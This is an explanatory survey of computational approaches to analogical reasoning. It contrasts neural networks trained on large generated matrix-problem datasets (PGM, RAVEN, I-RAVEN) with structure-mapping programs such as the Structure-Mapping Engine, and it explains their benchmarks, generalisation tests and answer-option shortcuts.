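# Analogical reasoning: learning from large problem sets or computing over structured representations

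## The question, and the terms it depends on

An analogy compares two sets of things whose members are related to one another in the same way, whether or not the members themselves are alike. Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analogy*, give the example that an arm is to a body as a branch is to a tree, usually written arm : body :: branch : tree. An arm is an extended part of a body, as a branch is of a tree. The analogy consists only of this shared relation, so it doesn't matter that flesh has little in common with wood.

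People use analogies to explain unfamiliar things (teachers compare electric current to flowing water), to solve problems and to persuade. Psychologists also use them in intelligence tests. Programs that solve analogy problems go back at least to 1964, when T. G. Evans wrote one for geometric puzzles. It worked from descriptions of the figures that he had prepared by hand. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks directly on such problems. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The two approaches rest on different ideas about what solving an analogy requires.

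Resemblance is not enough to solve arm : body :: branch : ? when the possible answers are tree, twig, leaf and torso. A solver that looks for the thing most like a body picks torso, and one that looks for the thing most like a branch probably picks twig. To arrive at tree, a solver has to find what a branch is an extended part of.

Some analogies hide this difference. Take mason : stone :: carpenter : wood. Masons resemble carpenters and stone resembles wood, so resemblance alone seems to get the right answer. Turney, in *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, writes that method down as a formula. Let simₐ(x, y) be the attributional similarity of two words, meaning how far their properties correspond. Then a solver could score any candidate analogy by

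score(A : B :: C : D) = ½ [simₐ(A, C) + simₐ(B, D)]

*From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of computational models of word meaning, gives a counterexample. Masons, carpenters, potters and glassblowers are all artisans, and stone, wood, clay and glass are all materials that artisans use. The formula should therefore score mason : glass :: carpenter : clay about as high as the original, even though it is not an analogy. The formula can also give a good analogy a low score. Turney's example is traffic : street :: water : riverbed. Traffic flows over a street as water flows over a riverbed, but traffic is not much like water, and a street is not much like a riverbed.

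The formula leaves out relational similarity, which is how alike two relations are, whatever items they connect. Turney treats it as a function simᵣ(A : B, C : D) that takes two pairs and returns a number, whereas simₐ takes two single words. A solver that answers the mason question with the resemblance formula has used a shortcut, meaning it got the right answer without using the relation the problem is meant to test. Shortcuts make analogy scores hard to interpret, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the solver used the relation.

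### Entities, attributes, relations and mappings

The vocabulary for describing an analogy comes largely from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), Gentner treats a situation as a system of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Later writers often call the objects *entities*. An attribute is a statement about one thing, such as LARGE(x), while a relation is a statement about two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y). A statement can also take other statements as its arguments. For example, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x colliding with y caused y to strike z.

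Gentner uses these terms to distinguish analogy from other kinds of similarity. A newly discovered star system that resembles ours in both its objects and its relations is *literally similar* to the solar system. The hydrogen atom, pictured as an electron circling a nucleus, is *analogous* to the solar system because the relations carry over but most attributes, such as the sun's yellow colour, do not. A sunflower that looks like the sun shares attributes with it but no interesting relations, and Gentner calls this a mere-appearance match. The analogy 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because both rest on the relation "twice as great as".

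A structured representation lists the entities, their attributes and the relations between them, and records which entity fills which role. The roles matter because REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) and REVOLVES-AROUND(sun, planet) contain the same three words, but only the first is true. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, say more generally that a structured representation captures how known building blocks fit together, so a solver can reuse them in new arrangements.

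A situation can always be given more than one structured representation. LARGE(x), for example, can be an attribute of x or shorthand for a relation between x and the typical member of its class. Gentner's rule is to choose the form that matches how people think about the situation. That is reasonable in psychology, but it leaves a programmer to decide how to represent each situation before any matching starts.

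A solver given descriptions of two situations looks for a mapping, which assigns each entity in the familiar situation (the source) to its counterpart in the situation to be completed or understood (the target). In the opening example, arm maps to branch and body maps to tree. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, reports general agreement that people match objects by their roles in a common relational structure. A mapping is useful because it lets the solver make guesses about the target. For example, if sun maps to nucleus and planet to electron, the statement that the sun attracts the planet suggests that the nucleus attracts the electron. The guess can be wrong, so the solver has to check it against what is known about the target.

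### Four kinds of problem

In an analogy problem, the solver has to find a relation in one set of items and apply or match it in another. Experiments on people and machines mostly use four formats.

The four-term analogy is the oldest of these in psychology. An example is horse : donkey :: wolf : ?, where people tend to choose fox. The solver either produces the answer or chooses it from a list, which makes shortcuts easier because the wrong options may be recognizable without solving the analogy. The terms can be pictures as well as words. Ichien and colleagues use images of cars and car parts.

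Part mapping means matching the parts of one object to the parts of another. In *Children's Performance on a Spatial Analogies Task* (1977), Gentner showed children and adults a picture and asked, "If the mountain had a knee, where would it be?" No single point on a mountain is the correct knee, but the answers should keep the parts in order, with the head above the shoulders, the shoulders above the stomach, and so on down to the feet. Gentner scored each set of answers by counting reversals. Someone who places the parts of a face from top to bottom as nose, mouth, eyes, chin has made two, since the eyes belong above both the nose and the mouth.

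A matrix problem is a grid with one cell missing, and the solver has to infer the rules that govern its rows or columns. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, uses grids of geometric figures. Digits show the principle in less space:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | ? |

Each row rises by two, so the answer is 7. The finished rows are the sources and the unfinished row is the target. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues write the rules of a visual matrix as triples of relation, object and attribute. For instance, the triple [progression, shape, colour] means that the shade of the shapes changes in a steady direction along the rows or columns. A hard matrix combines up to four triples. They also note that a solver with enough ingenuity could justify any of the candidate answers, and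 that the right one is in practice the one with the simplest justification.

Letter-string analogies come from the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell. In one example, abcd changes to abce, and the solver must decide what ijkl should change to. The last letter moved one step along the alphabet, so the answer is ijkm. The problems get harder when the target does not line up with the source. If the target is iijjkkll, the natural answer is iijjkkmm, and to reach it a solver has to switch from treating the string as eight letters to treating it as four pairs. Cognitive scientists call this re-representation, and it is difficult for any method that fixes its description of the problem before comparing the strings.

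### One question or two

Ichien and colleagues (2021) began by asking whether analogical reasoning has to be learned from scratch, by training a deep neural network on massive numbers of problems, or whether a solver can do it by computing similarities between structured representations.

The case for end-to-end training is that nobody has to write a description by hand, deciding in advance which entities and relations matter. The network learns perception and reasoning together, from raw input to final answer. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* that even very simple networks can learn to make analogies this way, and that the choice and presentation of the training data matter more than an elaborate architecture.

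Advocates of structured representations point out that people who take a Raven test get general instructions and no practice, and that the test is interesting as a measure of intelligence only because the problems are new. On this view, a system that needs tens or hundreds of thousands of practice problems is doing something else. Barrett and colleagues, who train networks on matrix problems, concede that people who prepare too much can learn tricks specific to the test and so invalidate it. But most structured models have relied on descriptions that the modeller coded by hand, and cannot start from an image or a text.

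Battaglia and colleagues call the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end learning a false one. For analogy, the question combines two choices that a designer can make separately. One is whether the solver receives explicit structure or only raw input. The other is whether it learns its comparison procedure from analogy problems or gets it some other way. All four combinations exist.

| | Comparison not learned from analogy problems | Comparison learned from analogy problems |
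|---|---|---|
| **Explicit structure given** | Structure-Mapping Engine | Analogical Matching Network |
| **No explicit structure given** | GPT-3 | Wild Relation Network |

The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from the 1980s built on Gentner's theory, takes two descriptions written in predicate logic and returns a mapping between them. Its programmers wrote the matching procedure, and it needs no training. The Analogical Matching Network also starts from symbolic descriptions, but it is a neural network that must learn to match them. In *Neural Analogical Matching*, Crouse, Nakos and colleagues (2020) trained it on 100,000 synthetic analogies made of randomly generated structures and deliberately avoided building the matching rules into it. The Wild Relation Network of Barrett and colleagues takes the panels of a matrix problem as pixels and learns from a large set of such problems to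 score each candidate answer.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested it on analogy problems without training it on them. Language models don't fit neatly on either side of the original question because, as Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) observe in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, they have no built-in structure designed for analogy and no explicit training on it.

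The table's categories are less clear-cut than they look. The Wild Relation Network gets a fair amount of help, because its panels come already separated and labeled by position, and its architecture compares them in pairs. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that matrix problems typed out as digits give GPT-3 something close to symbols, so it doesn't have to pick objects out of an image. "Not learned from analogy problems" can only mean that nobody deliberately trained GPT-3 on them, since web text may well contain some.

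Even so, the grid helps in interpreting experiments. Ichien and colleagues framed the dispute along one diagonal, from the Structure-Mapping Engine's corner to the Wild Relation Network's. Systems in those two corners differ in both choices, so if one does better, the score alone does not show whether the structure or the comparison procedure is responsible.

### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Both sides appeal to how little practice a good reasoner needs, but the terms for this have changed meaning between fields. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defines them by what the prompt contains. In the few-shot setting, the prompt includes some worked examples of the task, typically a few dozen, and the model's weights do not change. The one-shot setting allows one example, and the zero-shot setting allows only an instruction in ordinary language. *A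 Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinctions. Webb and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean *without direct training*, which describes how the model was trained rather than what its prompt contains.

A solver can meet one of these conditions without the other. A network trained on a million matrix problems needs no examples in its input to solve another, but it has had extensive practice. The useful definition of zero-shot requires both that the solver has had no training on that type of problem and that it sees no worked examples of it. Few-shot then means solving a type of problem from a handful of worked examples.

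A worked example is another complete problem given together with its answer. The source side of an analogy doesn't count as one because it is part of the question, as abcd → abce is in the letter-string problem. Musker and colleagues give their problems in runs of four and reveal the earlier answers along the way, so by this definition only the first problem of each run can be zero-shot.

Two kinds of test measure how well a system generalises beyond its training. An out-of-distribution test keeps the type of problem and changes the values, rules or combinations. Barrett and colleagues built several. In one, the training matrices use only the lower half of the range of sizes or shades and the test matrices use the upper half. In another, every test matrix has a rule about the colour of shapes, but no training matrix does. An out-of-task test uses a type of problem the system never trained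 on, such as having a network that learned to label the parts of objects solve analogies about them.

Deciding whether a task is new takes some judgement. Ichien, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy*, trained networks to complete four-term analogies by choosing among pictures, then tested them on finding the matching spot anywhere on a second car. They count this as a new task, but others might call it the old task with hundreds of answer options instead of a few.

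None of these terms measures total experience, so a system that is zero-shot on analogies may have had a great deal of practice at something else. The structure-based model in the same study solves analogies with no analogy training, using a fixed similarity measure to compare descriptions of car parts. But it first had to learn to recognise the parts, which in the 2021 version took 30,000 computer-generated images with every part labelled. The networks it was compared with trained on 27,000 analogy problems. GPT-3 had no analogy training either, but its training text ran to more than 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

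## Training neural networks on large sets of analogy problems

A network that starts with random weights needs many problems to learn from, but intelligence tests are short. Raven's standard test has 60 items (Yang and Kunda, 2023, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*). To train networks, researchers therefore write programs that generate matrix problems by the hundred thousand. The Wild Relation Network of Barrett and colleagues is a good first example because it gets from pixels to an answer in a few simple steps.

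### One problem, from pixels to answer

In an example matrix, the number of shapes per panel rises by one from left to right. The top row has panels with one, two and three shapes, the middle row has four, five and six, and the bottom row has two and three, followed by a missing panel, so the correct answer has four shapes. The network receives the eight panels of the matrix and eight candidate answers, each as a greyscale image 80 pixels square.

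1. A small convolutional network, a type that detects local patterns in images, turns each panel into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It handles every panel separately, so the vector for the three-shape panel contains nothing about its neighbours.
2. The program attaches a label to each vector giving the panel's position in the grid.
3. It puts the vector of one candidate, say the panel with four shapes, together with the eight vectors from the matrix.
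4. A second network, g, receives these nine vectors two at a time and produces a new vector for each pair. With training, this output might come to indicate that one panel has one shape more than the other.
5. The program adds up the outputs for all the pairs, and a third network, f, turns the sum into a single number, the candidate's score.
6. The program repeats this for the other seven candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

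As a formula, the score of candidate k is

s_k = f_φ( Σ g_θ(y, z) ), summed over all y, z in X_k = {x₁, …, x₈, c_k}

Here x₁ to x₈ are the vectors of the matrix panels, c_k is the vector of the candidate, and θ and φ are the weights of g and f. The nine vectors form 81 ordered pairs, including each vector paired with itself. Addition discards the order of the pairs, so only the position labels indicate which panels share a row.

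To measure how wrong the scores are, the program converts the eight scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), and takes −log p for the right candidate as the error. If an untrained network gives every candidate the same score, the right one has a probability of 1/8 and the error is 2.08. If the right candidate's score then rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, its probability becomes 0.51 and the error drops to 0.67. After every 32 problems, the program works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These corrections reach f, g and the convolutional network, so perception and comparison change together. The network is told only which candidate was right, not that the panels contain shapes or that the number of shapes matters.

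The design differs from an ordinary image classifier in two ways, and Barrett and colleagues checked what each contributes. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that received all sixteen panels at once, answered 42.0% of test problems correctly, where guessing gives 12.5%. A ResNet that scored the candidates one at a time reached 48.0%. The Wild Relation Network, which also compares panels in pairs, reached 62.6%. (Ichien and colleagues trained a network with the same pairwise comparison on their car analogies.)

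### How the problems are generated

Barrett and colleagues' Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) dataset has 1.42 million problems, with 1.2 million for training, 20,000 for tuning and 200,000 for testing. To make a problem, a program picks between one and four of the relation-object-attribute triples described earlier. Five relations, two kinds of object (shapes and lines) and five attributes yield 29 usable triples. For example, [XOR, shape, position] means that a place in the third panel of a row holds a shape if exactly one of the first two panels has a shape there. The program then chooses values that obey the rules, fills in the attributes that no rule governs, and draws the panels. In the harder version, these ungoverned attributes vary at random from panel to panel as a distraction.

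Removing the random variation raises the Wild Relation Network's score from 62.6% to 78.3%. The attribute that a rule concerns makes an even larger difference. On problems with a single rule, the network got 80.1% right when the rule concerned the number of items and 26.4% when it concerned their size. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble telling similar sizes apart. If so, some of its errors are perceptual, and an end-to-end score can't separate these from errors of reasoning.

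The other main dataset, RAVEN, has 70,000 problems, with 10,000 for each of seven arrangements of objects. In *RAVEN*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) argued that PGM lacks variety despite its size, so a network could fit the data and appear to reason. PGM problems have 1.37 rules on average, compared with 6.29 for RAVEN problems. Their program generates problems from a grammar, much as a sentence generator would. It divides a scene into components (such as left and right halves), gives each component a layout, and fills the layout with objects. Each component has its own rules, which apply along the rows. An attribute can stay constant, progress in steps, follow arithmetic (the third value is the sum or difference of the first two), or take the same three values in a different order in each row.

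College students who had practised on simpler problems scored 84.41% on a sample of RAVEN. The Wild Relation Network scored 14.69%, barely above chance, and the best network in the paper scored 59.56%, though it also received the grammar's description of how each panel was organised. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solver that needed no training. It received a symbolic description of every panel and the list of possible rules, counted how many rules each candidate satisfied, and scored 100%. A short program can therefore solve RAVEN by search once it is given the entities, attributes and rules. The networks have difficulty deriving that description from pixels.

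### New combinations, new attributes, new values

The Wild Relation Network scored 62.6% on PGM's neutral test, whose problems come from the same generator settings as the training problems. A network that received only the eight candidate answers, without the matrix, scored 22.4% (22.8% in the paper's breakdown by number of rules). The answers alone therefore provide a little information, but most of the Wild Relation Network's score depends on the matrix.

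Barrett and colleagues built seven more tests that keep the format but change the content, each with its own training set. The table shows the Wild Relation Network's 2018 scores on new problems of the kind it was trained on and on the changed problems. The last column gives the highest score on the changed problems in two later comparisons, *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) and *DIO* (Yuan and Song, 2025). These highest scores come from several different networks.

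| Test problems contain | Trained kind, 2018 (%) | Changed kind, 2018 (%) | Changed kind, best in 2025 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing new (neutral) | 63.0 | 62.6 | 99.6 |
| sizes or shades between the trained ones | 79.0 | 64.4 | 93.2 |
| a new pairing of familiar attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 98.3 |
| a new pairing of familiar triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 98.3 |
| a triple absent from training | 63.4 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
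| rules about line type, absent from training | 59.5 | 14.4 | 30.1 |
| rules about shape colour, absent from training | 59.1 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| sizes or shades beyond the trained range | 69.3 | 17.2 | 39.3 |

Rows differ in difficulty even before the change, so scores are best compared within a row. In 2018 the network lost about 20 points when familiar rules appeared in new pairs and more than 40 when a rule applied to something it had never applied to before. By 2025 the best networks had nearly solved the neutral test and the new pairings. They had made much less progress on attributes that carried no rule in training, where the score of 16.9% on shape colour is close to guessing.

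The network's training may even hurt its performance on this test. In the training set, the shades of shapes never follow a rule and often vary as a distraction, so a network that learns to ignore them does better during training. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, but might be unsure what it means for sizes.

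Accuracy on values beyond the trained range has been just as hard to improve. Yuan and Song's network scores 99.5% on the neutral test but 18.9% on the test with values beyond that range. The network that scores 39.3% in the table has a form of built-in structure, because it divides each panel into separate objects before reasoning about them.

Training a network to identify a problem's rules as well as its answer improves its scores on some of these tests. Barrett and colleagues also trained the Wild Relation Network to output a string of twelve ones and zeros showing which relations, objects and attributes the matrix used. Its neutral score rose to 76.9%, and its score on new pairings of attributes rose from 27.2% to 51.7%. It answered 87.4% of problems correctly when it got the string right and 34.8% when it did not. Rule labels helped Yuan and Song's network more, raising its score on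 new attribute pairings from 39.5% to 98.3%. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports a related effect in models that process both images and text, which did better on harder PGM-style problems when training also expressed the images as text.

But the labels did not help with values outside the training range. On those problems, the Wild Relation Network's score fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, and Yuan and Song's from 18.9% to 13.8%. The labels are also a partial structured description that somebody had to supply for every training problem, so a network that needs them gives up some of the advantage claimed for end-to-end training.

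*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) also tests this kind of generalisation, using new matrices. The test problems contain shapes that never appear in training, but the sizes, shades and rotations are the same as in training.

### How RAVEN gave away its answers

A multiple-choice dataset also needs wrong answers, and the way a program makes them can undo the rest of the design. In RAVEN, Zhang and colleagues made each wrong option by taking the right answer and changing one attribute. They did this partly to make the problems harder, since a solver would have to notice a small difference. Suppose the right answer is a medium-sized dark pentagon. The options might then be these:

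| Option | Shape | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | medium | dark |
| B | pentagon | large | dark |
| C | pentagon | medium | light |
| D | pentagon | medium | dark |
| E | circle | medium | dark |
| F | pentagon | small | dark |
| G | pentagon | medium | white |
| H | pentagon | tiny | dark |

Six of the eight options are pentagons, five are medium-sized and six are dark. Only D has the most common value for every attribute, and D is the right answer. Anyone can find it by counting, without looking at the matrix.

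Researchers identified the flaw in 2021 and released a corrected version, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, which keeps the matrices and replaces the answer options. Its program starts with the right answer and makes a second option by changing one attribute, such as replacing a pentagon with a square. It then copies both options with a second attribute changed, making four, and copies those four with a third attribute changed, making eight. Four options are then pentagons and four are squares, and the other two attributes also split evenly, so counting how often each value appears doesn't reveal the right answer.

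The correction lowered some networks' scores and raised others'. In Yuan and Song's comparison, CoPINet, a network designed to contrast the candidates with one another, falls from 53.0% on RAVEN to 22.8% on I-RAVEN. (Małkiński and Mańdziuk give it 43.2% on I-RAVEN with their own training set-up, so the size of the fall is uncertain.) In the same comparison, SAVIR-T rises from 94.0% to 98.1%. One likely reason is that the new wrong options are easier to reject, because they differ from the right answer in 1.7 attributes on average, while the old ones differed in one. A network that scores each candidate separately can't use the shortcut of counting across the options, so removing that shortcut didn't hurt it. The best networks of 2025 score above 99% on both versions, so neither version now separates strong networks from one another.

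### Choosing the wrong answers on purpose

Hill and colleagues had already turned this weakness into a training method. Since the wrong options determine whether a network can succeed by a shortcut, a designer can choose them so that only the intended reasoning works. Their visual problems have a source row of three panels and a target row of two, with four candidates for the missing panel. For example, the number of shapes might increase across the source row, and the colour of the lines should then increase in the same way across the target row. The problems use four relations (XOR, OR, AND and progression) and seven domains in which a relation can appear, such as line colour and shape size.

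Hill and colleagues also made a version with numbers, which shows the idea more easily. For example, if the source is the set 2, 5, 9 with the answer 9, the relation is "largest", so the answer for the target set 4, 1, 7 is 7. If the other options are random numbers such as 23, 31 and 40, a solver can ignore the source, because 7 is the only option with a simple relation to the target. If the other options are instead 1, 6 and 12, which are the target's smallest number, range and sum, every option follows from the target by some rule, and the solver needs the source to know which rule to use. Hill and colleagues call training on such options *learning analogies by contrasting abstract relational structure*.

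They confirmed that networks use shortcuts when they are available. They removed the source row, the half of the analogy that defines the relation, from the visual problems and trained a network on the rest of each problem. The network still reached 97% when the wrong options were chosen at random. With contrasting options it levelled off at 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Training with contrasting answer options also improved generalisation. Hill and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 questions that covered 42 combinations of source and target domain, then tested them on seven other combinations. On test questions with contrasting options, the networks scored 83% after contrastive training and 58% after training with random options. When the test used values between the trained ones, the scores were 93% and 45%. For values beyond the trained range, they were 62% and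 43%, and that result required training on a mix of both kinds of question.

Their own comparison only partly supports their claim that the training data matter more than the architecture, since both affected the scores. They ran the new-combinations test on four architectures, including the Wild Relation Network. The four scored between 72% and 79% with random options, and between 82% and 95% with contrasting options. Every architecture improved, by between 5 and 23 points. But the best and worst were still 13 points apart after contrastive training, and the Wild Relation Network, which uses pairwise comparisons, scored highest. Later architectures have raised the scores further on the same contrasting problems. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 98% for new combinations, up from 87% for the original network, and 74% for values out of range, up from 62%, which leaves a 24-point gap on extrapolation.

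The method is also limited in practice because the designer must already know the possible relations to write a wrong answer that follows a different one. Hill and colleagues tried two substitutes on the number problems, where contrasting options gave 89% accuracy and random ones 25%. Generating many random options and training the network only on those it scored highest gave 77%. Training a second network to propose confusing options gave 62%.

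Song and Yuan (2025), in *Johnny*, extend the argument to matrix problems. They reason that a network trained to score candidate answers learns the boundary between correct and incorrect only from the wrong options it has seen, so it would need every possible wrong option to learn that boundary exactly. Instead, their network learns a set of 256 vectors that it can combine to represent any training panel. During training, it must also give low scores to the vectors that don't fit the answer. This raised its PGM neutral score from 97.9% to 99.0% and its score on in-between values from 81.0% to 87.3%, but its score on values beyond the trained range only rose from 18.7% to 18.8%. More wrong options seem to improve a network's accuracy inside the range it trained on, but to do very little outside it.

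### Leaving a rule out

The PGM tests mostly measure whether networks can apply a familiar relation to a new attribute or value. In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) instead withheld entire relations from training. Li deleted every I-RAVEN training problem in which any attribute follows the progression rule, then tested networks on problems with that rule. In a second condition, Li also deleted problems with the arithmetic rule.

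Two of the three networks, CoPINet and DCNet, receive images. The third is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Li trained it from scratch on written descriptions of the panels, which give a code for each object's shape, size, shade and angle, so it doesn't have to extract them from pixels. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| Network | One rule omitted: trained rules | One rule omitted: omitted rule | Two rules omitted: trained rules | Two rules omitted: omitted rules |
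|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 31.5 |
| CoPINet | 58.5 | 30.3 | 72.8 | 16.1 |
| DCNet | 56.9 | 36.4 | 77.4 | 23.9 |

The transformer does best throughout, but its accuracy still drops by about half when one rule is missing from training and by two-thirds when two are. Errors in perception can't explain the drop, because the transformer started from attribute codes. Explicit attributes alone do not give a network a rule that its training never required. The transformer's 47.0% accuracy with one rule missing is still well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so some of what it learned from the other rules must have carried over.

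Li also found that partial scores overstate how well the network solves the problems. On the simplest arrangement, with one object in each panel, the transformer predicted 96.9% of the individual codes in the missing panel correctly when progression was the omitted rule, but it chose the right option only 45.3% of the time. The options often differ in only one or two codes, so a single mistake can make the network choose the wrong one.

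Małkiński and Mańdziuk obtained a similar result with a milder change. In one of their tests, colour and size stay constant along the rows in every training problem and follow some other rule in every test problem. The other attributes follow all the rules during training, so the network practises each rule. Their network, PoNG, scores 95.9% on ordinary I-RAVEN and 44.7% on this test, the best of the fourteen networks they compared.

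### Consequences for zero-shot analogy

None of these scores is zero-shot in the sense defined earlier, because every network trained on tens of thousands to more than a million problems of the type it was tested on. Most of the trained networks couldn't even attempt another type. The Wild Relation Network, for example, requires eight context panels with fixed position labels, but a four-term analogy has only three. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe PoNG as versatile because it does well on several kinds of analogy problem, but they train it from scratch for each one and adjust how it groups the panels, so only its design carries over between tasks.

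The out-of-distribution tests are therefore the closest evidence. End-to-end training can teach a network relations that it applies to new pairings of familiar material, which is part of analogical reasoning and more than memorising problems. But if the same network performs near chance when a familiar rule applies to shape colour for the first time, there is little reason to expect it to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem.

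Training on tasks other than analogies may transfer better. Małkiński and Mańdziuk also report results on analogies between photographs of everyday scenes, with four options each. A zero-shot method, which relied on a network trained only to label images, chose correctly 86.0% of the time when the wrong options were random and 50.3% when they were hard to tell from the right one. PoNG, which used a similar image network and trained on 150,000 analogies, scored 92.0% and 70.5%, a lead of six points on the easier version and about 20 on the harder one.

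## Computing an analogy by matching entities and relations

A program can compute an analogy without prior training on analogies if it starts with a description of each side. It also needs a standard for comparing mappings between the two sides, and a way to find a good mapping among an enormous number of bad ones. The most influential standard is Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983.

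### Structure-mapping theory

The theory puts three constraints on a mapping.

1. *One-to-one mapping.* Each entity in the source has at most one counterpart in the target, and the reverse. If the sun maps to the nucleus, it can't also map to the electron.
2. *Matched arguments.* If two relations match, the things that fill their roles must match too, in the same order. Anyone who pairs REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) with REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus) has thereby paired planet with electron and sun with nucleus.
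3. *Systematicity.* A connected system of relations is preferable to a collection of relations that have nothing to do with one another.

The 1983 paper is mostly about the third constraint and mentions one-to-one mapping only in a footnote, which allows for exceptions. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, made the first two constraints strict when they turned the theory into a program. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, still use all three, plus the ability to produce new inferences, to check whether a program follows the theory.

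Systematicity explains something odd about the comparison between the atom and the solar system. People who hear it conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter, although the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet. The two facts have the same form. The difference is that mass belongs to a system:

F = G · m_sun · m_planet / R² = m_planet · a_planet = m_sun · a_sun

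Here F is the gravitational force, G a constant, R the distance between the bodies, and a the acceleration of each. The force on both bodies is the same, so the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet goes round the sun. If the planet were the heavier body, the sun would go round it, and if the attraction weakened, the distance would grow. Similar equations hold for the atom, with electric charges in place of masses in the formula for the force, so the analogy carries over the whole system but not temperature, which does not appear in the equations.

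The systematicity rule depends only on how statements connect, not on what they are about. Gentner's example is the comparison of heat with water. Suppose someone knows that a vessel contains water and has a lid, and also that puncturing a vessel of water causes the water to flow out. The second piece of knowledge is the useful one for thinking about a warm house in winter. Under systematicity it is preferred because CAUSE ties its parts together. A rule that favours causes would give the same result, but Gentner rejects such a rule because it would exclude analogies that are not causal. The result under systematicity still depends on what the description contains, so a causal link can't count if whoever wrote the description left it out.

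Some psychological evidence supports the principle. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite experiments in which adults judged analogies sounder when the two sides shared a connected system of relations. The experiments also found that such a system helped eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, with difficult mappings. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) argue that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a wide range of mental processes, from visual perception to changes in people's concepts.

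### The Structure-Mapping Engine on the solar system and the atom

A small invented version of the classic example is enough to follow the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) by hand. The source, the solar system, has three statements, the last of which contains three others:

- YELLOW(sun)
- GREATER(TEMPERATURE(sun), TEMPERATURE(planet))
- CAUSE(AND(GREATER(MASS(sun), MASS(planet)), ATTRACTS(sun, planet)), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun))

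The target, the atom, has four, and none of them gives a cause:

- GREATER(MASS(nucleus), MASS(electron))
- ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron)
- ATTRACTS(electron, nucleus)
- REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus)

**Local matches.** SME first pairs every relation in the source with every relation of the same name in the target. It then pairs whatever fills their roles. This produces five matches between relations.

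| Match | In the solar system | In the atom | Entity pairs it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sun has more mass than planet | nucleus has more mass than electron | sun–nucleus, planet–electron |
| B | sun is hotter than planet | nucleus has more mass than electron | sun–nucleus, planet–electron |
| C | sun attracts planet | nucleus attracts electron | sun–nucleus, planet–electron |
| D | sun attracts planet | electron attracts nucleus | sun–electron, planet–nucleus |
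| E | planet revolves around sun | electron revolves around nucleus | sun–nucleus, planet–electron |

SME allows match B, although it looks strange, because the relation in both statements is GREATER. It can match different quantities, such as TEMPERATURE and MASS, because they are only ways of referring to a number. SME pairs two entities only when a match between relations requires it, so it never tries most of the possible pairs.

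**Consistent clusters.** Each match, together with everything beneath it, forms a cluster. SME records which clusters can't be part of the same mapping. A and B both use the atom's only comparison of masses, so a one-to-one mapping can include just one of them. D requires the sun to correspond to the electron, so it conflicts with all the others. SME also discards any match whose arguments can't match.

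**Merging.** SME then joins consistent clusters that belong to the same larger statement in the source. A, C and E are all part of the CAUSE statement, so they become one mapping. D is also part of it but conflicts with them. Finally, SME tries to join the remaining pieces. B can't join a mapping that contains A, and D can't join anything, so three candidate mappings are left: A, C and E together, B alone, and D alone.

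**Scoring.** Each match starts with some support and passes 80% of its support down to the matches beneath it. Suppose every match between relations of the same name starts with 0.5, which is one of SME's scoring rules. The ATTRACTS match then passes 0.4 to the pair sun–nucleus, and the REVOLVES-AROUND match passes it another 0.4. SME combines these contributions as 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.4) = 0.64, and the comparison of masses adds more. The pair sun–electron gets only 0.4, from D. A mapping's score is the sum of the support for its matches, so the mapping made of A, C and E scores highest by a wide margin. SME implements systematicity in this way, because an entity pair gains support from all the matched structure above it.

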